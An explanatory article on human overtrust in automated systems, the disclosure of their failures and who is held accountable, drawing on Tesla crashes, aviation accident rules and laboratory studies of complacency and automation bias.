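# Overtrust in automated systems, failure disclosure and accountability in driving, aviation and medicine

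## What overtrust, failure disclosure and accountability mean

Overtrust in automation means trusting an automated system more than its reliability in the situation warrants. Researchers have studied it for decades among pilots and control-room operators, and more recently among drivers and doctors. Failure disclosure means telling users, regulators, investigators, injured people or the public that a system failed or can fail. Accountability concerns who must answer for the resulting harm: the person using the system, the company that built it, or the organisation that deployed it.

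A crash in California raises questions of overtrust, failure disclosure and accountability. Shortly before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla on Interstate 80 in Fairfield sped past road flares and cones into the back of a parked Highway Patrol car. The patrol car's emergency lights were flashing, according to the Highway Patrol statement in Deccan Chronicle's *California* (2026). Two officers standing behind the car ran clear, and two sitting inside it were seriously injured. The 22-year-old driver, who was sober, told officers that he had been asleep with the car's Full Self-Driving feature on, KQED reported in *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates*. Anyone using that feature must keep watching the road. If his account is right, he was relying on the car to do something it could not do.

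### Trust, reliance and reliability

In everyday speech, people often use "trust", "reliance" and "reliability" interchangeably. In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that later work draws on heavily, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude: the expectation that a machine or a person will help you reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and you have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as following a system's advice or leaving it unwatched. Reliability is how often the system does its task correctly under given conditions.

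In Lee and See's model, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the system, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Often they don't, as when an operator trusts a system but has no time to switch it on. A nurse may also doubt an alert but follow it because checking would take longer than the shift permits. The Fairfield driver relied on his car while he slept, in the minimal sense that nobody was watching the road, but this does not establish that he trusted it, since people also fall asleep at the wheel of ordinary cars. A questionnaire about trust therefore doesn't measure reliance, and researchers who record a driver's reliance on camera still have to infer trust.

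Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's actual reliability. Lee and See plot a person's trust on the vertical axis against the system's capability on the horizontal axis. Trust matches capability along the diagonal, while points above it represent overtrust and points below it distrust. They also define resolution, which is how finely trust tracks changes in capability. A driver who feels equally safe on a clear motorway and in fog has poor resolution. Functional specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function or mode instead of to the machine as a whole.

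An earlier Tesla crash, in Culver City, California, shows why specificity matters. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car was following another vehicle in a carpool lane with Autopilot on. The vehicle ahead moved right to avoid a fire truck standing across the lane. The Tesla stayed in the lane, accelerated, and hit the truck at about 31 mph. Within seconds, the task had changed from following a moving vehicle to stopping for a stationary one. A driver who trusts the car equally for both tasks can have about the right level of trust on average but far too much at that moment.

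In a 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, meaning overreliance on it, from disuse, meaning the neglect of automation that would have helped. Disuse gets less attention in crash reports because it rarely causes a crash. Lee and See give an example of misuse in which a cruise ship's crew let the vessel drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation malfunctioned, and an example of disuse in which paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

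According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often occur because designers set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the condition is. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 hospital patients develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An alert catches 18 of them but also fires for one in ten of the 980 patients without sepsis. Of its 116 alerts, 98 will be false. Staff who learn to ignore the alert are drawing on real experience, but they will also miss the 18 real cases it catches.

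Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "abuse" for automation that designers and managers introduce without due regard for its effect on human performance. The operator is then left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. They argued that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so part of what looks like a user's mistake can start with a decision by designers or managers.

### What the automation does and what people must still do

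For cars, the usual scale of automation comes from SAE International, an engineering society. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full driving automation). The most important boundary here is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 1 feature helps with steering or with speed, and a Level 2 feature, which SAE calls partial driving automation, helps with both. At both levels, the person in the driver's seat must supervise constantly and steer, brake or accelerate as needed, according to SAE's summary chart (2021). From Level 3 upwards, the feature performs the whole driving task while it is on, at least under set conditions, and the standard calls it an automated driving system. A person using a Level 3 feature must drive when the feature requests it, whereas Level 4 and 5 features make no such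 request.

In SAE's standard, a level describes the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in the next street. The human's role is the one the design expects, whatever the human actually does. In SAE's own example, a driver who stops monitoring the road while adaptive cruise control is on is neglecting the role of driver but still has it. The plain-language guide *Driving Automation Definitions* gives a shorter rule: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". The levels are therefore not evidence of how drivers actually behave.

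A product's design and name can obscure the difference between driver assistance and self-driving. Some Level 2 systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel but not their eyes off the road. One of them, Ford's BlueCruise, was in use in two fatal crashes in 2024. Tesla first sold its system as Full Self-Driving, then renamed it Full Self-Driving (Supervised) after car experts and regulators complained that the original name misled people (Condon, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, 2026).

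Airliners carry several kinds of automation. An autopilot holds a heading or an altitude, or follows a programmed route. An autothrottle adjusts engine thrust, usually to hold a chosen speed. Flight-envelope protection limits or resists commands that would stall the aircraft, make it fly too fast or bank it too steeply. Most of these systems have modes, and a crew can understand what a mode does but be wrong about whether it is active. Training does not remove the problem. Lee and See cite the crew of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and failed to take manual control as it flew the aircraft into a crash.

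In medicine, automation mostly provides advice. Alerts warn of sepsis or dangerous drug combinations, image-reading software marks possible tumours on scans, and language models suggest diagnoses, write up consultations or draft replies to patients. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes clinicians as shifting from making decisions to reviewing AI output, which they accept, reject or revise, often with little insight into how the software reached its conclusion. The typical lapse differs from that in driving or aviation because clinicians usually have to judge a recommendation and then act on it, while drivers and pilots watch a machine act.

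### Complacency, automation bias and two kinds of error

Complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than needed to catch its failures. Automation bias means relying on a system's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. The two overlap in practice. Either can lead to an omission error, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Automation bias can also lead to a commission error, in which a person acts on the system's wrong advice. The examples below are hypothetical.

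| | Car | Cockpit | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complacency | A driver answers messages while a Level 2 system steers | A crew stops checking airspeed because the autothrottle has always held it | A doctor barely skims AI-written notes after months without a mistake |
| Automation bias | A driver changes lanes on the strength of the blind-spot light alone | A crew accepts the computer's fuel estimate without comparing it with the gauges | A radiologist looks only where the software has put marks |
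| Omission error | A driver brakes too late for a stopped truck because no warning sounded | A crew misses a slow hydraulic leak because no alert appeared | A radiologist misses a tumour that the software left unmarked |
| Commission error | A driver enters a one-way street the wrong way because the navigation screen shows a turn there | A crew shuts down a healthy engine after a false fire warning | A doctor gives an uninfected patient antibiotics after a false sepsis alert |

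Usage varies between authors. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, define automation bias more broadly, as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information, and they trace both kinds of error to it. Authors agree more about when the lapses occur. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found complacency when people had several tasks at once and the manual ones competed with the automated one for attention. AHRQ associates complacency with highly reliable systems and automation bias with time pressure and heavy workload, and hospitals often buy these tools to reduce that workload.

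An error of either kind does not prove overtrust. A pilot who obeys a warning that is right 99 times in 100 will sometimes obey a false one, even though their trust may be well calibrated. To show overtrust, a researcher needs to know how reliable the system was in that situation and what the person could have known about its reliability. An account of a single accident seldom includes both.

### Who learns of a failure

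Failure disclosure has five audiences, and a company can inform one while withholding information from another. Users need to know a system's limits before they use it and, where possible, when they reach those limits. In 2024 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating Tesla's self-driving feature after crashes in fog and other poor visibility. Condon reports that the feature failed to alert drivers to take control in those crashes. NHTSA has since raised the investigation to a level that could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles.

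Regulators need to see patterns across many events that each look like bad luck on their own. In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order of 2021 requires companies to report certain crashes involving driving automation, and the Food and Drug Administration collects reports of medical device malfunctions, injuries and deaths in a public database called MAUDE.

Investigators need a detailed record of the individual event because people's accounts of it are often wrong. In June 2026, a Tesla left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and killed a 76-year-old woman inside her house. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but the NTSB concluded that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator hard. The Fairfield driver's account may prove more accurate, but it is also a driver's own description of what happened.

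Injured people and their families need enough information to find out whether automation played a part and to bring a claim, but the company they would be suing often holds the data. The public, which includes future buyers and everyone else on the road, tends to be the last to get information. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two deaths in the United States in crashes where Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops from the reports, so readers can't learn why they happened.

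### Finding causes and assigning fault

What a company or driver is willing to disclose depends partly on how the listener will use it. The listener may be investigating causes, to learn what would have to change to prevent the accident from happening again, or fault, to decide who should pay, lose a licence or go to prison.

Civil aviation rules separate accident investigation from the pursuit of blame. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind international civil aviation, sets the terms for accident investigations. Their sole objective is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability, according to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*. Courts and regulators can still pursue fault, but the *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015), from the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, requires them to do so in separate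 proceedings. The usual argument for the separation is that witnesses speak more freely to someone who is not building a case against them.

Annex 13 also sets a timetable for disclosure. IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a chart from the international pilots' federation, lists a preliminary report with factual information within 30 days, a public final report within 12 months, and a public interim statement on each anniversary of the accident. A country whose citizens were among the victims may send an expert to visit the scene and receive the factual findings. States do not always meet these requirements. ATC News' *ICAO strengthens global framework for accident investigations, addresses conflicts of interest* reports that ICAO is tightening the annex because of doubts about whether some recent investigations into accidents linked to suspected unlawful interference could proceed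 independently or be completed.

Road crashes and medical injuries have no worldwide equivalent, and even where a separate investigator exists, the distinction between cause and blame can get lost when others report the findings. The NTSB found that the driver in Katy had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator. When Scripps News republished the AP story, it wrote in its summary that federal investigators said the driver was "to blame". He may well be, but a verdict of blame gives everyone a reason to stop investigating before they learn why he pressed the accelerator and whether he mistook it for the brake. An inquiry into causes would go on to examine both.

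### How the three subjects connect

People base their trust in an automated system on what they see it do, and they mostly see it succeed. A driver whose car has handled several hundred commutes has good evidence about how it handles commutes, but almost none about how it handles a fire truck parked across the lane. Such failures are rare for any one person but much less rare across a million cars, so an individual can learn about them only if somebody collects the reports and passes them on. When failures stay hidden, even sensible people can trust a system more than its reliability justifies, though hidden failures are not the only cause of overtrust.

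Who gets blamed for a failure affects what is disclosed about it. If a company can blame a crash on an inattentive driver, it has less reason to record it as a system failure, warn other drivers or change the design. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a driver a "moral crumple zone", meaning a human operator who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

The argument has limits. Some users deserve the blame they get, and the prospect of blame may keep others watching. Bengio and colleagues list greater human accountability for decisions among the proposed remedies for automation bias. More disclosure can also lead to disuse, because vivid reports of rare failures may drive people away from a system that is safer than they are. Definitions alone cannot settle these matters. Experiments and accident records are needed to determine how much blame on users starts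 to protect a bad design, and how much bad news makes users give up a good one.

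## Theories of why people rely on automation too much

Most theories of overreliance began with pilots and plant operators, decades before cars could steer themselves. They differ on whether the problem starts with the job that automation leaves to people, what people believe about the machine, or how they divide their attention. Some researchers doubt that checking a reliable system less often is a mistake.

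### The job that automation leaves behind

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the oldest of these accounts, hardly mentions trust. It covers industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argued that designers tend to see the operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rest. The operator's remaining job is usually to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

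Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After years of watching a machine do the work, an expert may perform like a novice. Operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong, which demands more skill than normal operation. They also need to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, whereas a driver who looks up from a phone has only seconds to understand the situation.

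Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

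Bainbridge's most serious objection is that a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator can't follow the computer's reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. A radiologist would be in the same position when checking software that finds tumours too faint for the human eye.

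None of this requires people to trust automation too much. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night to keep operators from switching the process to manual. And an operator who misses a signal after an hour of watching may simply be tired. Grier and colleagues (2003) attribute missed signals to a long drain on effortful attention, and cite studies in which people on watch reported fatigue, restlessness and headaches. If they are right, telling such people to trust the machine less will do little good, and a break would help more.

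Bainbridge's remedies depend on how fast a failure unfolds. For failures that take only seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the process. For slower failures she recommended regular hands-on control or simulator practice, and she concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. Airlines can retrain pilots in simulators, but car buyers have no equivalent.

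Parasuraman and Riley's later concept of automation abuse is close to Bainbridge's complaint about leftover jobs. They added that how well people monitor automation depends on their workload, how reliable and consistent the automation is, and how conspicuously it displays its current state. They wrote that trust, workload and risk all influence whether someone switches automation on, but that these factors interact, and individuals differ so much that it is hard to predict what any one person will do.

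### Trust that rests on the wrong evidence

Lee and See attribute much of the problem to a mismatch between people's trust in a system and what the system can do. In their model, trust has three bases, which Lee had earlier identified with the psychologist Neville Moray. Performance is what the system does and has done. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as they intended. A driver who has had two hundred smooth commutes has information about performance. If she knows that the system finds lane markings with cameras, which low sun can dazzle, she knows something about process. If she knows that the designers meant it for motorways, she knows its purpose.

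When people lack one kind of information about an automated system, they infer it from another kind, which can lead them to trust the system too much. A driver may infer from smooth steering on a motorway that the car understands roads in general.

People can also trust a system before they have used it. Lee and See report a study by Muir and Moray in which operators read a description of what an automatic system was for. The operators began with high trust in the system's purpose and only later came to trust its dependability and predictability. A product name such as Full Self-Driving also describes a purpose, and buyers read it before they drive the car.

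Lee and See argue that people's trust usually comes mainly from feelings, and also from categories and reputations, rather than from calculation. In one experiment they cite, people responded more slowly to warnings when false alarms occurred, but gossip that understated how often they occurred counteracted the effect. They also think that feelings influence reasoning more than the reverse, which may be one reason why a correct warning in a manual can fail to reduce a driver's confidence.

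Even well-founded trust has to change quickly when a system's capability changes. If fog makes a driving system less capable, the driver is in danger until their trust adjusts. Lee and See call trust temporally specific when it follows a system's capability from moment to moment instead of its long-run average.

Evidence in Lee and See's review suggests that trusting people may be better at noticing when automation fails. Singh and colleagues gave people a questionnaire meant to measure a tendency to complacency. In a condition where the automation's reliability stayed constant, high scorers later detected 53.4% of its failures and low scorers only 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the evidence, but leave this for others to investigate. The difference in detection rates is a reason not to use a questionnaire to screen out "complacent"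 pilots or drivers.

Calibration also assumes that somebody can tell how often the system is right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that the idea suits only "small-world" problems, in which the options and possible outcomes are known. They imagine a hiker who follows an AI tool's correct advice about the shorter of two paths, then slips and is hurt in a storm because that path has no shelter. Whether the hiker trusted the tool too much is beside the point, because path length was the wrong thing to ask about. In medicine, a biopsy can show whether software was right about a tumour, but no test can show whether a frail 85-year-old should have the operation. The objection is much weaker when the result is easy to check, such as whether a car stops for a fire truck.

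Benk and Sokol's second criticism, which applies in every setting, is that researchers often measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance by counting how often users follow a system's advice. Using the same measure for both fails to separate trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, which is the distinction on which Lee and See built their model.

### Attention that goes elsewhere

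A crew may know that an autothrottle can fail and still not notice when it does. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute such cases to other tasks drawing attention away from the automated one. Their review found complacency in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not remove it. The review also found that automation bias affected both individuals and teams, and that neither training nor instructions prevented it.

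Parasuraman and Manzey argue that automation bias, which researchers had mostly treated as a faulty shortcut in decision-making, depends partly on the same attentional processes as complacency. For example, a doctor may look straight at a test result that contradicts the software's advice and fail to take it in.

In this model, the traits of the person, the situation and the automation interact over time. When people neglect monitoring and no harm follows, they become more likely to neglect it again, while noticing a failure makes them less likely to. With a very reliable system, neglect almost never does harm. The model therefore predicts that monitoring will be worst where failures are rarest, without assuming that anyone holds a false belief.

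### The case for checking less

It may also be sensible to pay less attention to a system that seldom fails. Moray, who had helped to develop the theory of trust in automation, made this objection with Toshiyuki Inagaki in 2000. *Complacency*, an article from the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes them: "To claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator". They thought the fault might lie in poor system design.

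The rational view starts from operators' limited attention. An operator who is looking at the autopilot is not watching other traffic, and anyone who divides their attention will eventually miss something. If complacency means monitoring too little to catch the system's failures, everyone who misses one looks complacent in hindsight. On this view, an investigator must first work out the best rate of checking, and may call the operator complacent only if they checked less often than that.

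The best rate of checking depends on the kind of fault. If a fault stays visible for ten seconds before it does harm, looking every ten seconds catches all such faults, and looking every twenty catches half. Looking every ten seconds is the best policy as long as the harm each look can be expected to prevent outweighs the effort of looking. Greater reliability doesn't change this until it reduces the expected harm below that effort, and then the best policy is never to look.

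Other faults, such as a slow leak, do harm that builds up until somebody notices. Suppose each check takes effort *c*, faults arise *f* times an hour, and an unnoticed fault does harm *h* per hour. With *T* hours between checks, a fault goes unnoticed for *T*/2 hours on average, so the effort and harm per hour add up to *c*/*T* + *fhT*/2. This total is smallest when *T* = √(2*c*/*fh*). If faults become a hundred times rarer, a rational operator will wait ten times as long between checks.

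Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, modelled the best monitoring strategy for a flight simulation in which people had several tasks, one of them automated. The best strategy in their model was the same however reliable the automation was. When they applied the model to data from earlier experiments, people whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored less efficiently, which is consistent with complacency, but became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson took this trend as evidence against complacency, which should deepen as the automation's clean record grows. These people still fell short of the optimum, which is a problem for the view that people rely on automation rationally.

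Jokinen and colleagues (2021) apply similar reasoning to drivers who multitask. Their model assumes that drivers adapt as well as they can, given limited attention and uncertainty about whatever they aren't looking at.

A driver who scored perfectly on such a benchmark could still be unsafe, because the right amount of monitoring depends on whose interests are counted. Watching the road is boring for the driver, but a pedestrian the driver fails to see may be killed. A driver who correctly weighs only their own interests can therefore watch the road far too little to protect other people.

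### Telling complacency from sensible neglect

Both views predict that people will look less often at a reliable system, so finding that they do doesn't show which view is right. A better test would fix the failure rate, tell participants what it is, and set a penalty for each look and each miss. The experimenter could then calculate the best rate of checking and compare it with how often participants look at the system before anything fails. Participants who check at about that rate are monitoring rationally and those who check far less are complacent, regardless of whether the system later fails or they miss the failure.

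Changing the consequences of a miss would also help distinguish between the theories. If people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, they should check more when misses become more serious, as long as the benefit outweighs the effort. If attention follows habit and the demands of other tasks, checking will change little. Eye-tracking can provide another test by showing when a person looks directly at a wrong reading and doesn't react. A theory about how often people choose to look can't explain that kind of miss.

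*Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis from Flinders University in Australia, compared people using decision aids with a statistical optimum and found their performance highly inefficient. But an inefficiency score alone doesn't show whether people rely on an aid too much or ignore it too often.

### What 10,000 trouble-free miles can prove

Someone rationally monitoring an automated system needs an estimate of how often it fails. Outside the laboratory nobody provides one, and most drivers have only their own experience to go on. Suppose a driver has covered 10,000 miles with a Level 2 system and never had to correct it. What failure rates does that record rule out?

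If failures occur at random, on average once every *M* miles, the chance of driving 10,000 miles without one is e^(−10,000/*M*). Statisticians usually reject a value of *M* only if it would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the lowest value they would not reject is about 3,300 miles, where 10,000/*M* equals 3. This is called the rule of three: after *n* trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. If a system failed on average once every 14,400 miles, about half of its drivers would complete 10,000 miles without a failure.

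The United States has roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles driven, based on recent NHTSA figures. Our driver cannot rule out a failure every 3,300 miles, a rate about 30,000 times higher. Failures and fatal crashes are different things, since a driver may catch a failure and most crashes kill nobody. But if one in 30,000 failures ended in a fatal crash, a system that failed every 3,300 miles would match the national rate. Showing directly that a car does better than that rate would take about 300 million miles without a fatal crash, or 30,000 years of driving at 10,000 miles a year.

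The calculation also gives the driver's evidence too much weight, because it assumes that future miles will resemble past ones. Ten thousand miles on a dry motorway provide almost no evidence of how the system will perform in fog. A driver who follows the rational view, checking exactly as often as the apparent failure rate warrants, could therefore still check too little.

### When a better system makes things worse

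Making a system more reliable can let more hazards through if its user pays less attention as failures become rarer. Suppose a system handles 90 of every 100 hazards and its user catches 80% of the other ten, so two get through. The manufacturer then improves the system so that it handles 95. The user now sees fewer failures, pays less attention, and catches only half of the remaining five, so on average 2.5 get through.

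To break even, the user must catch at least three of the five, or 60%. In general, if a system handles a share *r* of hazards and the user catches a share *u* of the rest, the share that gets through is (1 − *r*)(1 − *u*). Halving the system's failures reduces that share only if the user's miss rate less than doubles. The next table gives the catch rate that keeps the total at two as the system improves.

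| Hazards the system handles, out of 100 | Hazards left to the user | Share the user must catch |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 80% |
| 95 | 5 | 60% |
| 97 | 3 | 33% |
| 98 | 2 | 0% |

Once the system handles 98 hazards, even a sleeping user does no worse than the attentive user of the original system. The danger in this example is in the middle range, where the system is good enough that the user stops paying attention but still needs that attention to be safe. This calculation treats all hazards as equally serious and equally easy to spot. In practice, an improvement may remove the easy failures first and leave the user with the hard ones, which would make 60% harder to reach. People may also use a better system in places where they would not have used the old one.

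The 80% and 50% catch rates in the example are invented, and none of these theories predicts how far a real person's attention will fall when a system improves. Researchers have not settled on one theory either. Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, list effort, situation awareness, trust, vigilance and mental workload as rival explanations of how people perform with automated systems, and they call the theoretical waters muddied.

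The explanations imply different remedies. If Bainbridge is right, the remedy is to redesign the job or train people for it. On Lee and See's account, it is to show users more about what a system can do and how it works. Parasuraman and Manzey's account suggests removing competing tasks, and the rational view suggests changing the effort of checking or the consequences of a miss. Laboratory experiments can compare these remedies, but researchers also need to measure the size of the effect where people use the system. For example, a driver who moves from the system that detects 90 hazards to the one that detects 95 might go from catching 80% of its failures to catching 70%. The upgrade would then help, because 1.5 hazards would get through instead of 2, but if the driver caught only 50%, 2.5 would get through and the upgrade would do harm.

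## Laboratory experiments on monitoring automation and following its advice

In a laboratory, experimenters can set how often a system fails and count how many failures each person catches. The best-known experiments used desktop flight simulations, mostly with students or other volunteers who were not pilots. Participants missed faults that were in plain view and followed instructions that their own instruments contradicted.

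### Monitoring a system with steady reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments on 40 people. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described what appears to be the first experiment, with 24 adults. Each person used a joystick to keep a moving target centred and pumped fuel between tanks, while a computer monitored four meters for malfunctions. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. When the computer missed one, the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer drifting and press a key.

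For some people, the computer's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block (87.5%) for half of this group and 9 of the 16 (56.25%) for the other half. For everyone else, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. After the fourth block, people with the alternating system caught more than 80% of its failures, while the constant group's rate stayed low. The difference was statistically significant in every block after the first. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off to simulate a total breakdown. The constant group improved but still detected fewer malfunctions than the alternating group.

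People monitored the computer better when its reliability changed than when it stayed constant. The level of reliability mattered less, since people whose computer missed seven malfunctions per block did not do significantly better than people whose computer missed two. A rational monitor has reason to look more often at a changing system, because each look also gives information about how reliable it currently is. That doesn't explain why people neglected a system that failed every minute and a half. The instructions may be part of the reason, because the experimenters told people to focus on the tracking and fuel tasks, though they also said that the computer was imperfect and needed supervision. With only 24 people spread over four arrangements, a moderate effect of the reliability level could easily have gone unnoticed, and other experiments have found that people catch more failures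 when a system fails more often.

In the 1993 paper, Parasuraman and colleagues also had people do the monitoring task alone. People with only this task caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the computer's reliability varied. So the failures were easy enough to see, and people missed them because they were busy with other tasks. This fits the attention-based account in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. But people with the alternating system monitored better without doing worse at tracking or fuel management, so they must have had some attention to spare.

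### Following an aid that the instruments contradict

The complacency experiments compared different kinds of automation. Testing whether having an aid at all makes people miss things requires a group without one. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without an aid in a simulated flight task. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed figures for an experiment with the same design and number of participants.

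Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights lasting just over eight minutes. They tracked a target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever they passed a waypoint on a map, and responded when gauges entered a red zone. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this half that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid gave 88 correct prompts, failed to announce six events, and gave six wrong instructions.

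| Type of event | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%, compared with 3% for students without it. Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. The 6.0 in the right-hand column comes from subtraction from the totals, and is expected because students without an aid had no wrong instructions to follow. Skitka counted any response to an unannounced event, right or wrong, as noticing it. That lenient scoring probably explains why the unaided students did so much better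 on those six events than on the other 88.

According to the experiment's published abstract, participants without automation outperformed those with it. This is true of the unannounced events but not of the total score. Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on the unannounced events as 65%, but the group missed an average of 2.44 of the six, which is 59% accuracy. The 65% may have come from the commission errors.

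With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. If those rates held, an aid like this would raise the total score as long as it failed on fewer than about one event in five. But the score weights every event equally. If a mistake on an event where the aid failed did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on any other event, students would have been better off without the aid. In a cockpit the ratio could be much higher, for instance if the aid handled routine radio calls well but failed to report a fire.

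On average, these students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. By the usual definition they were closer to distrust than to overtrust, but they still relied on its silence and followed it when it was wrong. Students who saw the aid as taking over responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more errors of both kinds. It is unclear whether believing in the aid's reliability also led to errors, because Skitka writes that students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the correlations in the accompanying table, as labelled, show the opposite.

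### Two-person crews and professional pilots

Airlines put two pilots in the cockpit partly so that one can catch what the other misses. In a second experiment, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also published separately, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. On average they missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, they would both miss the same event only about 10% of the time, but the pairs had no detectable advantage over the people working alone. One reason may be that the co-pilots also had to work through 75 multiplication problems, which would have made them less useful as monitors.

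Students who had been taught about omission and commission errors followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 among those with ordinary training. Only telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" on the screen. No form of training reduced omission errors, in which people miss an event that the aid fails to report. The screen looks normal in these cases, so people have no wrong instruction to check.

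Professional pilots made these mistakes too, so students' inexperience may not fully explain them. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that in one test, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, despite a reminder about five other indicators of fire. Their choice was partly reasonable, because an airliner can fly on one engine and a crew that ignores a real fire may lose the aircraft. But if they had time to check the other indicators, shutting down the engine without doing so was a commission error.

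In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the traditional dials. Experimentally making the pilots answerable for their performance had no significant effect. Mosier, Skitka and Heers report that when the pilots later explained their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A pilot who has shut down a healthy engine may therefore sincerely describe signs of fire that never appeared. This is a problem for studies that use interviews to find out whether people checked the automation.

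### Following a robot in a staged fire

Participants in desktop simulations are not in danger, so Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech staged an emergency to see what people would do if they thought they were. Each of 26 participants first followed a robot in an ordinary navigation task, in which it guided half of them badly. Minutes later, the experimenters set off fire alarms and released artificial smoke. When the robot offered to guide the participants out, all 26 followed it, including those it had guided badly.

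Robinette said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* that the team had expected some people, but not all, to trust the robot. He and his colleagues concluded that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning. Twenty-six people is a small sample for such a broad conclusion. Only 13 of them had seen the robot guide them badly, and even if only 79% of all such people would follow it, there would be a 5% chance of seeing all 13 do so. Because everybody followed the robot, the experiment can't show whether its earlier mistakes reduced their trust.

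People may also have had reasons for following the robot that had little to do with its navigation. A robot in a smoky building seems to have been put there to help, and participants may have assumed that a university wouldn't let an experiment hurt them. The team acknowledged, in an account from the Georgia Tech Research Institute, that it didn't know why people do or don't trust machines. The result shows that people will follow a robot after seeing it fail, but it doesn't establish that they overtrusted it.

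### More automation and worse recovery

In these experiments the automation either monitored a task or gave advice. Automation can also do more of the work, which may make it harder for a person to take over when it fails. A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. The analysis divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. A system has a higher degree of automation if it covers later stages or does more within a stage.

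The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by how well people performed. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. Tau averaged +0.51 across 16 experiments for routine performance, and −0.34 across nine for performance after the automation failed completely and people had to do the task by hand. More automation therefore tended to go with better routine performance but worse performance after a breakdown, a pattern called the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall farther.

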